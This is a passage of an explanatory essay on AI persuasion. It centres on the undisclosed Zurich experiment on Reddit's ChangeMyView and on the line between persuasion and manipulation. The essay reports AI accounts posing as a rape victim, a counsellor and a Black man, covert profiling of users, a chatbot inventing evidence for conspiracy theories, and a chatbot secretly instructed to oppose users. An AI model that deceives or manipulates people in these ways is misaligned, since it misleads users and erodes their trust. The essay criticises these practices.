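Suppose someone thinks that nine in ten chatbots are honest, which is odds of 9 to 1. If honest and dishonest chatbots are both receptive 80% of the time, a receptive manner is no evidence either way, because it multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.8 = 1 and leaves them at 9 to 1. It would count slightly against a chatbot if people who meant to mislead were more likely than others to choose that manner.

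Receptiveness may be better evidence of a person's intentions than of a chatbot operator's, because stating an opponent's case fairly takes effort that someone who only wants to win might not make. A chatbot can do it easily, whatever its operator intends. A good paraphrase shows that the model has processed what the user wrote, but the claims that follow may still be false. The user has to check them and look for what they leave out.

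### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView without telling members, moderators or Reddit. Their unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes replies to 1,061 posts, each randomly assigned one of three kinds of reply. For one kind, another model inferred the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history.

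Posters award a delta to a comment that changes their view. They gave one to 18% of the personalised comments, 17% of the generic ones, and 9% of those from a model trained on past winning comments. The rate for human comments was about 3%.

The gap between AI and human comments is less informative than it looks. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human commenters. The 3% figure covers everyone who replied, including people who wrote a quick line, whereas a model had picked each AI reply from 16 drafts. The analysis also left out more than half of the posts because they had been deleted.

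Many of the comments also contained lies about who was writing. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the forum moderators' announcement, lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A reader who gave such a comment a delta may have been responding to the invented identity rather than the argument. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the released comments for their use of identity and claims to authority.

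The moderators said they would have refused permission. They objected that people had become research subjects without consent, and that the team had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the university's ethics commission again. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the instructions for the profiling model stated that the users had given informed consent. SWI swissinfo.ch reported concerns that the profiling might have broken data-protection law.

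Other researchers objected that the experiment harmed the forum as well as individuals. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether members will still trust that they are not talking to bots, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't. This matters for receptiveness because people who suspect that any thoughtful reply may be automated have less reason to answer it thoughtfully.

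The Zurich team apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study. They said that a person had checked every comment for harm and that a realistic test required people not to know about it, because real manipulators would not announce themselves. The second point is methodologically reasonable, but it does not explain why the accounts needed to claim to be abuse survivors, and it does not give the team a right to run the test on people who had not agreed to it.

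The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and told the moderators that the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers at first refused to withhold the results but later agreed not to publish them. According to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), probably nobody will ever fully assess whether the researchers' conclusions were right.

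### Persuasion and manipulation

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, draws the usual distinction between persuasion and manipulation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation avoids that process by deceiving them. By this standard, the invented survivors on Reddit were manipulative, because readers could not inspect experiences that never happened. The chatbot that made up evidence for conspiracy theories was also manipulative.

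The stealth chatbot is a harder case because users could weigh each argument about basic income but did not know that the chatbot had been instructed to oppose their view. Someone who knew would probably have discounted its arguments or looked for arguments on the other side. Hiding the chatbot's purpose therefore deprived users of information they needed to judge its arguments, even if every sentence was true.

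Receptive language can be honest or manipulative. "I see why you worry about the cost" is fair if the reply then deals with the cost. "I may be wrong about this" is deceptive if the chatbot has instructions never to change its position, and "as a parent, I share your concern" is a lie when a chatbot says it. A useful check is whether the method would still work if people knew about it. Refuting conspiracy theories passes this check, since the chatbot in *Just the facts* still worked when people knew it was meant to change their minds.

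### When moderation is the wrong aim

An extreme position can be correct, although researchers often treat less extreme positions as an improvement. One participant in the conspiracy experiments began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The chatbot's false evidence raised this to 99%, and the correction lowered it to 10%. The participant ended up much closer to the truth than at the start, but also far more extreme, having gone from 1 point away from the midpoint to 40.

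Moral questions raise the same problem. Someone who was completely opposed to slavery in 1850 held an extreme view, and a conversation that moved them towards the middle would have made their view worse. The middle of a scale also depends on which options the researcher offers. If one group is asking for rights that another already has, urging both to soften their positions demands more of the group without those rights.

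Reducing dislike of opponents is easier to defend, because people can stop despising each other without giving up their positions. But anger at someone who supports a real injustice may be warranted, and it can motivate people to oppose the injustice. Receptiveness need not remove that anger, since a person can state an opponent's case fairly and still condemn it. Problems arise when someone treats calm as the goal and any remaining anger as a failure.

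Whether it is acceptable to make people's views more moderate also depends on who is doing it. The stealth chatbot argued against basic income to supporters and for it to opponents. A company that secretly wanted to make its users more moderate would do the same, and many people who welcome depolarisation would object. The gun-control assistant that Argyle and colleagues tested is easier to accept, because people could see its suggestions and reject them, and their policy views did not change.

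### How large the danger is

The sceptics' best argument is that persuasion requires attention, which is scarce. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and the field experiment two months later supported this view. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting during one week in September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every twenty weeks. People who raise politics tend to be the most engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

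People may also be more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe, which would limit how far false beliefs spread. In the last of the conspiracy experiments, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the chat. Chats that refuted the theory lowered the share of participants who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while chats that promoted it raised that share by at most 9 points.

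The worried side can reply that rare conversations may still matter if each has a large effect. Suppose that one user in ten had a conversation like the open one about basic income. The average effect across all users would be

0.10 × 0.36 = 0.036 standard deviations

which is as much as eight weeks of stealth achieved. This assumes that people who choose such a conversation are as easy to persuade as people assigned to one, which may be too generous. But it needs no secret instruction to millions of users, and more people may come to ask chatbots for political advice. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Hackenburg and colleagues' conclusion that what remains to be settled is "how, where, and on whose behalf" AI will out-persuade people.

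Cost makes this somewhat more pressing. Simon cites an estimate of $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded by a language model, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful to a campaign but not revolutionary. A small effect could still decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues accept.

The sceptics have a stronger case about subtle slants in a popular assistant, where the only long experiment found little effect and some irritation. Their case is weaker for places where people already want an argument. Members of ChangeMyView had asked strangers to change their minds, so the Zurich accounts did not have to compete for attention. Outside auditors could catch a slanted assistant by repeatedly sending it the same questions and checking whether its answers change, as Velez and colleagues suggest. That would not expose an account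 posing as a person, and according to the Zurich team's draft, nobody on the forum said they suspected that AI had written the accounts' comments.
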